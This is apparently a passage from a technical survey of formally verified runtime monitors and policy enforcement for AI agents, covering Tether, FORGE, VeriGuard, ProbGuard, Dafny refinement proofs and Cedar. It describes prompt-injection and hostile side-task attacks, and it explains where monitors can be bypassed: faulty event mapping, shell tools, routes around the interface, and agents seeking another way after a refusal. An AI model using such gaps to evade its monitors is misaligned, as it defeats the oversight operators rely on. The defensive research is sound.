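For a correct version of the spending monitor, the statement "the total *s* is at most 500" meets the conditions. The total starts at zero. The monitor permits a payment of *a* dollars only if *s* + *a* ≤ 500, and in the same indivisible step it sets the total to *s* + *a*, which is still at most 500. A new day resets the total to zero. This argument holds for any number of sessions. For the faulty monitor, the statement fails the second condition because another session may change *s* between the check and the addition.

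The TLA+ Proof System (*TLAPS*) supports proofs like this, but people have to supply much of the reasoning. Sharma lists a TLAPS proof of EHV as future work and expects it to take months.

### Vacuous results

The sentence "every external message sent after the payroll file was read had an approval" is true if no agent ever reads the file. Logicians call this *vacuous truth*, and a policy can easily pass a check by accident because of it.

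Suppose the payroll policy watches for an event named *read_payroll*, but the workflow's tool is called *fetch_salaries*. The policy automaton then never leaves q0. Even with the mistaken edge in place, the search reaches six pairs, one for each node, and finds no violations. The checker reports the same result for the repaired workflow. If contradictory assumptions leave the model with no runs at all, every property holds, because no run can violate it.

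One way to detect this is to give the checker a claim that should fail, such as "no message is ever sent after an approval", and see whether it returns a counterexample. Another is to reintroduce a known fault, such as the mistaken edge, and confirm that the checker finds it. Xavier and colleagues counted a policy as applicable only if the events it names occurred in the workflow's traces, which would have exposed the wrong tool name.

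These precautions do not help if the policy is meaningful but wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. 96.1% of its translations were well formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. Newer language models may do better, but a checker given the wrong formula can still approve an unsafe plan, even though it checks that formula correctly.

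### Probabilities learned from past runs

A product search treats probable and improbable choices alike. Two systems instead estimate how likely a violation is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's runs and describes the state at each moment with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one state follows another. In the paper's household example, 31 of the 184 observed transitions out of the starting state turned the stove on, so the estimated probability is about 17%. These estimates form a *Markov chain*, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

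Recorded runs may miss some transitions, so ProbGuard adds a small constant α to the count of every transition that the domain's rules allow. If *nᵢ* observed transitions left state *i*, *nᵢⱼ* of them led to state *j*, and the rules allow *kᵢ* different transitions from *i*, the estimate is

(*nᵢⱼ* + α) / (*nᵢ* + α*kᵢ*).

While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold the user has chosen.

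Suppose we have recorded many runs of the payroll agent without a monitor. Once it has read the file, it next sends an unapproved message 2% of the time, obtains an approval and sends one message 48% of the time, and stops 50% of the time. After an approved message, the same probabilities apply again. The probability *p* that it never sends an unapproved message after reading the file then satisfies *p* = 0.50 + 0.48*p*, so *p* is about 0.96. The 2% risk at each step adds up to nearly 4% over the rest of the run.

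Warnings like this can come early enough to be useful. In driving scenarios, ProbGuard predicted violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that raised no false alarms. With household agents, prompting the agent again when the probability fell too low reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. In the strictest configuration, halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but fewer tasks were completed.

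*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates the probabilities while the agent works. It learns a *Markov decision process*, which separates the agent's choices from their uncertain outcomes, and analyses it with a model checker called Storm. For an agent that repairs software, the system can estimate the expected number of cycles to completion or the maximum probability of a successful fix. That maximum assumes the agent makes the best available choice at every step, which it may not do. For safety, the maximum probability of reaching a bad state would be more useful. AgentGuard is a proof of concept in which developers define the states by hand, and Koohestani gives no measurements of how well it predicts.

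The figure of 0.96 for the payroll agent means that about 96% of runs that reach this state stay safe, provided that future runs resemble the recorded ones and the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If those facts are the same for an email containing a planted instruction as for any other email, the estimate does not change when the agent opens it. Wang and colleagues also analyse how many runs they need to keep the error from limited data small. Such bounds assume that the monitored agent behaves like the one that produced the data.

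That assumption fails when an operator changes the language model or the prompt, or when an attacker interferes. Suppose unapproved messages rise from 2% to 20% and stops fall from 50% to 32%. The true probability of staying safe drops to about 0.62, but a chain learned beforehand still gives 0.96. Learning the chain during operation helps, but slowly if the system pools all its data. After 1,000 observations at 2% and 100 at 20%, the pooled estimate of the risk per step is only 3.6%. Koohestani mentions algorithms for drifting behaviour that could react faster, but they too need observations of the new behaviour.

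Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification cannot prove anything about unobserved paths. The payroll search found the path from summarise to send even though no agent had taken it.

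## How a verified policy decides a live tool call

In the search of the payroll workflow, the events *read*, *approve* and *send* were given, but a running agent produces tool calls. Ordinary software has to work out which events each call represents before the policy can be applied, and a proof about the policy does not cover that software.

### From tool call to verdict

Suppose the payroll agent has read the file, so the monitor is in state q1. The language model now outputs a tool call to email an outside accountant. The monitor handles the call in six steps.

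1. It intercepts the call before the mail tool runs. If some other component can also reach the mail server, the monitor misses whatever goes out that way.
2. It puts the call into a standard form. One mailbox can have several aliases and one file several names, so a rule that compares raw text may fail to match.
3. It maps the call to an abstract event, in this case *send*. If it mistakes the accountant's address for an internal one, it records no event and the policy has nothing to refuse.
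4. It evaluates the event against the policy and the stored state. The policy refuses a *send* in q1. But if the record of the file read arrives late, the stored state is still q0 and the email goes out.
5. It releases, holds or refuses the call. A held call waits for a person's decision. A refused call goes back to the language model as an error message, and the model may then look for another way to send the email.
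6. It updates the stored state. If the monitor crashes after it releases an approved email but before it records the *send*, the approval is still there for a second email.

Proofs usually cover the policy's decision and the state update, because these are functions on well-defined data. The mapping is the weakest point because it has to connect the policy to what the tools actually do. Its mistakes go unnoticed, since the monitor keeps applying a correct policy to the wrong events. The monitor then allows violations when the mapping misses events and blocks legitimate work when it adds spurious ones.

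For a tool with one narrow purpose, the monitor can look up the event by the tool's name. This doesn't work for a shell, because nobody can reliably predict from a command's text everything it will do.

### Running the command on trial

Normally, if a system runs a shell command to find out what it does, it is too late to block the effects. *Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, avoids this by running each command in a disposable file layer. The command can read the real files, but its changes go to a separate scratch area. A proxy holds each outgoing network request until Tether has checked it against the policy, and Tether pauses any process the command leaves running in the background. If the policy permits every action, Tether commits the changes to the real file system; otherwise it discards them.

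The proxy checks each network request against what the command has done so far, then forwards or drops it. Tether can't recall a request once the proxy forwards it. If a command makes a permitted request and later attempts a forbidden write, Tether can easily discard the file change but can't undo the request.

While the command runs, Tether records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and translates them into 11 abstract actions. To do this, it tracks which files each process has read. When a process writes to a file, Tether infers a *write* if the process has read no other files, a *copy* if it has read one, and a *concatenate* if it has read several. Anything the command prints to the terminal counts as a *read* by the agent, because the framework appends that output to the language model's text.

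The translation deliberately overestimates data flows. If a script reads one file and then writes an unrelated line to another, Tether still infers a copy. System calls don't show which bytes influenced which, so the translation must either infer too many flows or miss some.

Each file and network address carries a label with two parts. Its confidentiality is Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in increasing order, and its integrity is Trusted or Untrusted. We write ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ if ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁ in both parts. The *join* ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ takes the more restrictive value in each part, so

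(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted).

This ordering is a *lattice*, which means that any two labels have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The monitor's state is a triple ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of the agent's context, which is the text the model has received so far. P is the agent's privilege level, either user or administrator, and σ(r) is the label of the contents of resource r. The table gives slightly simplified update rules, where loc(d) is the label on the location of the folder that holds d.

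| Abstract action | Change to the state |
|---|---|
| read r; receive from network address r | T becomes T ⊔ σ(r) |
| write to r | σ(r) becomes σ(r) ⊔ T |
| create r | σ(r) becomes T |
| delete r | σ(r) returns to the lowest label |
| copy s to d; download s to d | σ(d) becomes σ(s) ⊔ loc(d) |
| concatenate s₁, …, sₙ into d | σ(d) becomes σ(s₁) ⊔ … ⊔ σ(sₙ) ⊔ loc(d) |
| send from context; upload a file | none |
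| escalate privilege to p | P becomes p |

Copying a file does not change T, because the file's contents never enter the language model's text. An agent that backs up a payroll file without reading it can therefore still send a message about lunch.

In the team's main example, an agent may consult a company's inventory, which is labeled Sensitive. It may also upload a status report, initially labeled Public, to an outside site. A simplified rule permits an upload only if the file's label is Public. The agent proposes three commands.

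| Command | Inferred action | Verdict | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload | allowed | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy | allowed | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload | refused | Sensitive |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command by itself would have to treat them alike. A monitor with a log of past events could refuse the third by looking for an earlier copy from the inventory to the report. But data can also pass through temporary files, and a rule language without recursion needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. With *m* kinds of copying action, chains of up to *k* copies need *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns, or 120 for *m* = 3 and *k* = 4. Tether passes the label along with each copy, so one rule covers chains of any length.

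### Seven theorems about one policy

The policy in the team's experiments has 24 rules, and if any rule refuses an action, no other rule can permit it. The rules, labels and updates are all definitions in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover, and the prototype monitor evaluates these definitions directly. The team proved seven invariants in Lean. They hold for every starting state and for every finite sequence of actions that the policy permits:

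- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided there was none in it at the start.
- Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it cannot raise its privileges.
- No action changes a protected system file, apart from listed exemptions.
- Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, the exemptions lapse for everything except cache files.
- Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
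- No data reaches a blocked host.
- If the task comes with a list of permitted hosts, the agent has no network contact with any others, apart from local hosts and the application's services.

The first theorem, for example, is proved by induction, with the invariant that the confidentiality of T is at most Sensitive. This holds at the start by assumption. Only reading a resource and receiving from the network change T, and the policy refuses both if the source is Secret. A permitted read or receive therefore sets T to the join of two labels that are at most Sensitive, which is again at most Sensitive. The full theorem also tracks the data itself, independently of the labels, which rules out Secret data reaching the context under a label that has become too low.

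The team used a language model to write the proofs. Lean checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, which reduces the risk of relying on the model.

The theorems assume that the inferred actions match what each command did. *Tether* supports this assumption with tests. In one, a program generated random workflows of file operations whose abstract actions were known, ran them using randomly chosen real commands, and compared the monitor's verdict and final state with the correct ones. In another, the team told an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash to leak labelled files or alter protected ones in ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the team repaired gaps such as untracked hard links (second names for the same file). The proofs could not have revealed these gaps because they take the abstract actions as given.

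### What 100% recall covers

The team evaluated the whole system by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding tasks. In some runs, the agent also pursues a hostile side task. The rules were the same for every run, but the team set the labels and lists of permitted hosts from each main task's description, without using information about the side tasks.

| | Smaller benchmark | Larger benchmark |
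|---|---|---|
| Hostile runs blocked | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 |
| Harmless runs wrongly blocked | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

For comparison, the team tested Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, on the same runs. It caught 91.6% of the hostile runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the team gave Auto Mode Tether's policy as text, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, below Tether's combined rate of 4.7%, but it caught only 89.2% of the hostile runs.

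Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, often during the installation of a package. Another seven came from contact with undeclared hosts. An operator might well want to know about these. The other 17 came from reads of secret or sensitive files. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens every file, so Tether has to treat the agent as having seen them all.

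All these figures count only runs that are *in scope*. A run is in scope if the team could replay it from start to finish and every action ran in the foreground, was visible to the tracing and corresponded to an abstract action. This excludes runs that use background processes or databases, and *semantic* attacks, where each action is permitted but the content does harm, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

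The exclusions are large. The paper classes 28.2% of runs in the smaller benchmark and 22.1% in the larger one as semantic, meaning that no monitor of this kind can catch them. A stricter policy that refuses all background processes and database access would intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%. The paper doesn't make clear what total these percentages are based on, so we can't calculate what share of all hostile runs the 344 represent. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the stricter policy, which would presumably be high in any project that uses a database.

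The 100% result is less surprising because the scope excludes attacks that break no rule. It still shows that the inferred actions were accurate enough for the rules to work on real commands. The reported false-alarm rates may be too low, because the team refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks. The runs were also recordings, so no agent could react to a refusal.

### Rules about what influenced an action

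Tether attaches its labels mainly to files. When several agents pass messages to each other, a record of which messages and tool results influenced each action may be more useful. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that stores this record as a graph. Its nodes are messages, tool calls and tool results, and an edge from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. When a language model produces a message, FORGE draws an edge to it from every message in the model's input.

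People write FORGE's policies in Datalog, a rule language developed for databases. One policy stops an agent from sending information outside if the message depends on both untrusted and secret material:

Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) and Tainted(e′)

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

The second rule refers to itself, so it follows influence back through any number of events and across agents. Two similar rules define HasSecret. On a finite set of facts, a Datalog program of this kind always finishes and gives exactly one answer, which matters because the tool call has to wait for the result.

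When an agent proposes an action, FORGE collects facts about the action, the events that led to it and the authenticated user, then evaluates the rules, with deny rules overriding allow rules. To avoid deciding from an outdated record, FORGE numbers the updates to the graph and waits until the policy engine has received every event that led to the action. This can still fail if a tool starts concurrent tasks that send messages before FORGE has registered them.

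Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every action is checked against the policy (complete mediation) and the facts used in the check are accurate. Unlike the Tether team, they don't prove theorems about particular policies. Complete mediation depends on small additions to the code of each agent framework and to two Python libraries for web requests. The guarantee doesn't cover agent code that opens a network connection without those libraries.

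Palumbo and colleagues tested the multi-agent case on MALADE, in which five agents assess whether a class of drugs is associated with a health outcome. An agent had to get a supervisor's approval in the same session before querying drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none in 15 trials with it. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents requested approval and tried again. This raised the average time per trial from 59 to 67 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

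Approval was always available in that experiment. The downside was greater on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. The agent there ran on GPT-4o, and in every condition below, the framework also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results as a simple defence.

| Runtime policy | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
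| Checks on where each action and its arguments came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| No consequential action once untrusted text is in the context | 0.6% | 33.2% |

FORGE enforced both policies, so the gap between 62.5% and 33.2% is due to the rules, not the enforcement mechanism. The more permissive policy can still allow a payment after the agent has read an untrusted page, if the user asked for the payment and its destination passes the checks.

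### Policy code with a proof

Few people who deploy agents can write Datalog or Lean. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model turn an English request into a Python function that decides whether to allow an action. The language model first lists ambiguities in the request for the user to settle. It then writes the function *p*, a condition C_pre on its inputs and a condition C_post on its result. After automatic tests, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

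{C_pre} *p* {C_post},

which means that if C_pre holds when *p* starts, C_post holds when it finishes. If the proof fails, the language model receives the error and revises its work, up to a fixed number of attempts.

At run time, another call to a language model extracts the function's arguments, such as a list of recipients, from the agent's text. The proof doesn't cover this step. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text asks the agent to email one recipient by address and another only by name, Dona Jhonson. The sample output lists her as dona@example.com, an address that does not appear in the text. A verified rule against outside addresses would check this guessed address, but the email might go to a different one. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model may formalise the request wrongly, so the user has to check the conditions by hand.

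The most useful experiment compared five responses to a violation, using agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and four types of attack. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 42.1% of their tasks, compared with 61.7% when they were not attacked.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
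| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

An agent that only receives an explanation can still carry out the forbidden action, and agents sometimes did. Blocking the action and explaining why restored task completion to roughly the level without attacks. The result was less favourable with Claude Sonnet 4, where agents under attack completed 85.1% of tasks with VeriGuard and 89.0% with no defence.

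The proof's contribution is less clear. Another language model, asked directly whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack, although the agents then completed only 40.2% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence for VeriGuard's way of intervening than for the proof. A proof could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark.

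### When refusals improve the agent's work

The AgentDojo results support a common objection to enforcement, that a safer agent is often less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found the opposite in simulated airline customer service. It used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where the airline's tools check that a request is well formed but don't enforce the airline's policy. If the agent cancels a booking against the policy, the tool reports success and the database is left wrong. With an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

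Reddy and colleagues added four *gates*, short deterministic functions that run before a tool changes the database. Each takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns *allow*, or *reject* with a reason. The gates check whether a booking is eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the agent is trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it has read a record before changing it. Nobody proved anything about these gates, so the study is evidence about enforcement in general, not about verification.

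The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with 250 runs in each condition. In a repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 8% without the gates. Success probably rose because a blocked cancellation leaves the database intact, so the agent can still finish the task correctly. In the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

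The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement. All 161 of its rejections were correct. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 rejections were correct, so a deterministic rule can still be consistently wrong. The gates also *fail open*: if a gate crashes, the call goes ahead. This avoids needless refusals in a benchmark, but it seems a poor choice for payments or other actions that people can't undo.

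Reddy and colleagues identify several conditions for gains like this. The tools must accept forbidden changes, the database and the call's arguments must be enough to decide the rule, and the tasks must lead the agent to break it. The evaluation must also check the database's final state, or it will miss the silent errors. In the retail part of the same benchmark, the tools already reject most forbidden changes. Adding gates there made no clear difference (40 of 64 runs succeeded before and 37 after), and the team attributes most of the drop to a bug in a gate. On another benchmark, the gate the team tried rejected nothing in 200 tasks.

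FORGE's results on the same two domains fit this explanation. Palumbo and colleagues found that average success across three stronger language models rose with enforcement from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks, but only from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did slightly worse on airline tasks with enforcement. Reddy and colleagues also tried their gates with GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. They treat this result as only suggestive because they ran the experiment only once, with five runs per task.

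The study leaves other explanations open. The team wrote and tested the gates on the same set of tasks, and did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Apart from the block, the reason returned with each rejection may also have helped the agent.

In one task, the user gives false information to obtain a cancellation. The agent has the rule but accepts the user's claim, so a better prompt probably wouldn't help. The gate checks the booking record, not the conversation. Agents with the gates succeeded in all 16 attempts, while no setup without them succeeded more than once in 16. In another task, a gate correctly blocked a forbidden change, but the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

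## How a proof is tied to the code that runs

Tether's monitor evaluates the same Lean definitions that its theorems describe, which is unusual. More often, a team proves something about a formal model but runs a separately written program, perhaps in another programming language. That program can violate a policy that the model satisfies. The strongest way to rule this out is a refinement proof.

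### Refining the payroll monitor

Suppose a programmer implements the payroll monitor using two variables in place of the states q0, q1 and q2. *Seen* becomes true when the agent reads the payroll file. *Approval* either holds the number of one unused approval or is empty. The program ignores approvals that arrive before the agent reads the file, and a new approval replaces an old one. While *seen* is false, the program delivers every message. Once *seen* is true, it delivers a message only if *approval* holds a number, and then empties *approval*.

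The proof starts by pairing each state of the model with the corresponding states of the program.

| Model | Program |
|---|---|
| q0 | *seen* is false, *approval* is empty |
| q1 | *seen* is true, *approval* is empty |
| q2 | *seen* is true, *approval* holds a number |

The program refines the model if three conditions hold:

1. The initial states correspond. The program starts with *seen* false and *approval* empty, which corresponds to q0.
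2. Every step has a match. If the program and the model are in corresponding states and the program takes a step, the model can take a step on the same input. The two steps produce corresponding events and lead to corresponding states.
3. The match preserves safety. If the model's step satisfies the policy, so does the program's.

With three states and three inputs, the second condition has nine cases. In q2, for example, a send makes the program deliver the message and empty *approval*. The model also delivers the message and moves to q1, so the states still correspond. In q1, both block the send and their states don't change.

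This kind of proof, called a *forward simulation*, uses induction to show that the program is safe if the model is. Any run of the program, however long, starts in a state that corresponds to the model's initial state, and each of its steps has a match in the model, so we can build a corresponding run of the model. Model checking has already shown that every step the monitored model can take satisfies the policy. By the third condition, every step of the program's run does too.

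Now suppose the programmer counts approvals instead of storing one. After *read, approve, approve*, the count is two and the model is in q2. A send lowers the count to one and moves the model to q1. The program would now deliver another message, but the model would reject it. No pairing of program states with model states removes this mismatch, so the proof fails and reveals the mistake. Tests might miss it, because *read, approve, approve, send, send* is the only one of the 243 possible five-event sequences that exposes it, and no shorter sequence does.

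The proof needs a mathematical description of both the program and the policy. It does not cover anything the program's description leaves out, such as retries inside the mail tool.

### Containment verification

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied refinement to an agent framework, which they believe nobody had done before. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Their Dafny code represents the language model as a method with no body that returns a value of type *Action*. The verifier has no code to inspect, so it must allow for every possible *Action*, including every possible file path or other argument. Verification researchers call this *havoc* semantics.

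A step takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′ when the language model issues action *a*, and it produces a boundary event *e*. A policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that is true of acceptable steps. If the framework refuses an action, the event has no outside effect. Writing M for the abstract model and I for the implementation, the proof uses a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events. The condition on matching steps is then:

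for every (s_M, s_I) in R and every step of I from s_I to s_I′ with action *a* and event e_I, M has a step from s_M to some s_M′ with the same action *a* and some event e_M, such that (s_M′, s_I′) is in R and (e_M, e_I) is in Q.

The soundness theorem states that if every step of the abstract model satisfies the model's policy Π_M for any sequence of actions, and the implementation refines the model, then every step of the implementation satisfies its own policy Π_I, no matter what chooses the actions.

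The proof uses the same induction as the payroll example. Whatever strategy chooses the actions, even one that uses the full history, the same actions can be fed to the abstract model. The first premise covers every sequence of actions, including this one, and by refinement the result also holds for the implementation. Moon and Varshney checked this argument in Dafny too.

The theorem is about events in the formal model, so applying it to a deployed system requires a further premise, *effect exclusivity*. Every external effect available to the agent must pass through the framework's action interface and correspond to a modelled event. This is complete mediation, with the added requirement that the model represents each effect.

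They tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework in which a workflow is a graph and a loop moves from node to node. The verified loop accepts four types of action and maintains three invariants:

- The agent reads only files under a chosen workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an allowlist.
- It never exceeds a fixed number of steps.

The first invariant may be weaker than it sounds, because the Dafny lemma states it as a test that each path starts with the workspace's path. A path could pass that test and still lead outside the workspace, unless other code first puts paths into a standard form.

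As with Tether, language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the verifier checked them. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a workflow. Generating the specifications and proofs took much more compute, at 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. The evaluation covers only two workflows.

The Dafny compiler then translates the verified code into Python. The guarantee therefore covers the generated Python, provided the compiler is correct, but not PocketFlow's original code. Moon and Varshney also ran the generated program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. The proof doesn't cover the code that turns the language model's text into an *Action*.

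There are three sources of failure: the refinement proof may fail, an effect may bypass the modelled interface, or the policy may leave out something people care about. Dafny reports a failed proof before deployment, but it can't detect a bypass or an incomplete policy.

### A safety claim about an empty list

One of the generated specifications had an incomplete policy. A language model that can see the code may write a specification that only restates what the code does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. For comparison, they repeated the process with the code visible.

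Every specification had to pass three checks. It had to parse and type-check, its proof had to fail after the pipeline reduced the inductive invariant to almost nothing, and its proof had to fail after a language model inserted a plausible error in the proof file.

The problem arose in a workflow that retrieves documents. Its sensitive operation adds a document to a list called *docs_read*, and only documents in *allowed_docs* may be added. But the template for the safety property had the fields *tool_calls* and *allowed_tools* instead, and the claim to prove was that every entry in *tool_calls* is in *allowed_tools*.

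When the language model couldn't see the code, it used *tool_calls* to stand for the documents, so the claim restricted documents under another name. When it could see the code, it noted that this workflow had no tool allowlist and left *tool_calls* unchanged at every step, so the list stayed empty and the claim was vacuously true. Dafny accepted the proof and the specification passed every gate, although the verified claim didn't restrict the documents.

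The gates missed this because they tested a different part of the proof, one that covers things like the step count and the recorded history. Planting an error can show only that a proof is sensitive to that error. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety claim applies to a non-empty list in at least one reachable state.

### Whether a more capable language model can break the guarantee

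Moon and Varshney describe their guarantee as independent of the language model's capability. This is true of the theorem, because its first premise covers every sequence of actions, including any cleverer sequence that a more capable model might choose.

The claim about a deployed system also depends on effect exclusivity, which the proof assumes. Moon and Varshney argue that the match between the specification and the running system is a property of ordinary code, so it doesn't weaken as language models improve. That seems right, but more capable models can be much more dangerous if effect exclusivity doesn't hold. A route around the interface may do no harm for years if no agent finds it, and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. The shared package service in the OpenAI incident was such a route. This is a good reason to follow Moon and Varshney's advice to put a sandbox underneath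 the verified framework.

A general shell tool removes most of the guarantee. If the allowlist includes a shell, a single command can read the payroll file and upload it while all three invariants hold, because neither the read nor the upload appears as an event. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that a shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent can do whatever the shell can do.

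They recommend narrow interfaces, such as a tool that only reads files in the workspace. The framework then has no action that could perform the upload. For agents that write and run code, this restriction may rule out much of the work people want them to do. The alternative is to infer the effects of each command, as Tether does.

### Weaker links between proof and code

Few teams prove refinement all the way down to the program that runs. The table lists four cheaper links, from strongest to weakest.

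| Link | How the program can still differ from the verified definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run the verified definition itself | The software that evaluates it has a fault | Tether |
| Compile the definition | The compiler mistranslates it | *Agenra*; the Python version of PocketFlow's loop |
| Conformance testing | The two disagree on an input that nobody tested | Cedar, described below |
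| Code review | The reviewers overlook a difference | Most software |

The top two rows give nearly the same assurance, and a mature compiler may well be more trustworthy than a little-used evaluator. Conformance testing, which runs the definition and a separate program on the same inputs and compares the answers, gives much less. Agreement on a million inputs is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the two will agree on the next one. Code review gives less still, because it doesn't produce a record of inputs on which they agree.

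The ranking concerns only how closely the program matches the definition, so a team may still have good reasons to choose a weaker link, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) did with Cedar.

### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for policies about who may do what. A request names a *principal* (who is asking), an action and a resource. The engine allows the request if at least one *permit* policy applies and no *forbid* policy does. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote an executable model of Cedar in Lean, proved theorems about the model, and wrote the production engine separately in Rust.

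The model has 1,673 lines and the proofs 5,714, compared with 15,693 lines of production Rust for the same components plus the parser. Four of the theorems describe the authorisation decision. A satisfied *forbid* policy always overrides any *permit* policy, a request with no satisfied *permit* policy is denied, every allowed request has a satisfied *permit* policy, and the order of the policies makes no difference. Another theorem shows that an optimisation, examining only the policies relevant to a request, never changes the decision. In the experiments in *Cedar* (2024), which introduced the language, the optimisation made authorisation 10 to 18 times faster on average.

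The longest proof concerns the *validator*, which checks policies before anyone uses them. If a policy causes a type error during a request, the engine ignores that policy. A *forbid* policy that refers to a misspelled attribute could therefore silently have no effect. The proof guarantees that a policy the validator accepts never causes such an error, provided that requests match the *schema*, a description of the application's data. The application's developers must get the schema right themselves. While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever.

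The team connects the model to the Rust engine by generating random policies, data and requests and running both on them. It does this every day for six hours per test target, which usually produces millions of inputs. The inputs need careful design because purely random policies mostly refer to things that don't exist and therefore only exercise the error handling. One generator's inputs reached every line of code, but many still ended in error handling. About a third of the conditions from another generator were simply *true* or *false*.

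Random testing found 21 bugs, ten of them by comparing the Lean model with the Rust code. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected a valid abbreviation in IP addresses. In another case, the model and the code measured string length differently, and the team eventually dropped the feature because it would have confused users. Tests of the Rust code alone found the other 11 bugs, eight of them in the parser and the formatter, which have no Lean model.

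Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The Rust engine incorrectly implemented the *in* operator, which checks whether something belongs to a group. Many permissions depend on this operator, but the tests never generated an input that exposed the error. They also missed the validator's endless loop, which would have been very hard to trigger by chance. Several other bugs were outside the scope of the tests. For example, the generators only produced well-formed policies, so they could not reveal bugs in how the parser handled malformed ones.

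The team could have compiled Lean code to C and run that. In tests, the Lean authoriser had a median time of 6 microseconds and the Rust one 10, so speed was probably not the main obstacle. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and someone debugging a failure might have to work through generated C. C also isn't memory-safe, so a compiler bug could create a security hole. The team considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 the available tools couldn't handle enough of Rust.

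### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

AWS uses Cedar to decide which tool calls agents may make in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against the stored policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* says that the company treats the language model as untrusted for security purposes. Once an operator attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. It also hides tools that the policies would always refuse, so the language model doesn't learn about them from the gateway. These protections apply only to calls that go through the gateway.

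In AWS's example, a policy allows platinum customers a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from an authenticated token, which the language model can't alter. The order quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the policy can limit the number but can't check whether it is what the customer wanted.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes its policies easy to analyse. An analysis tool translates them into logical formulas, and a solver searches for requests with a particular property. The tool can find a *permit* policy that a *forbid* policy always overrides, or show that an edit allows requests the old version refused. The translation needs its own proof. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in the translation can silently make an analysis wrong and are hard to catch by testing alone. SymCert is a Lean framework for building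 analyses with proofs.

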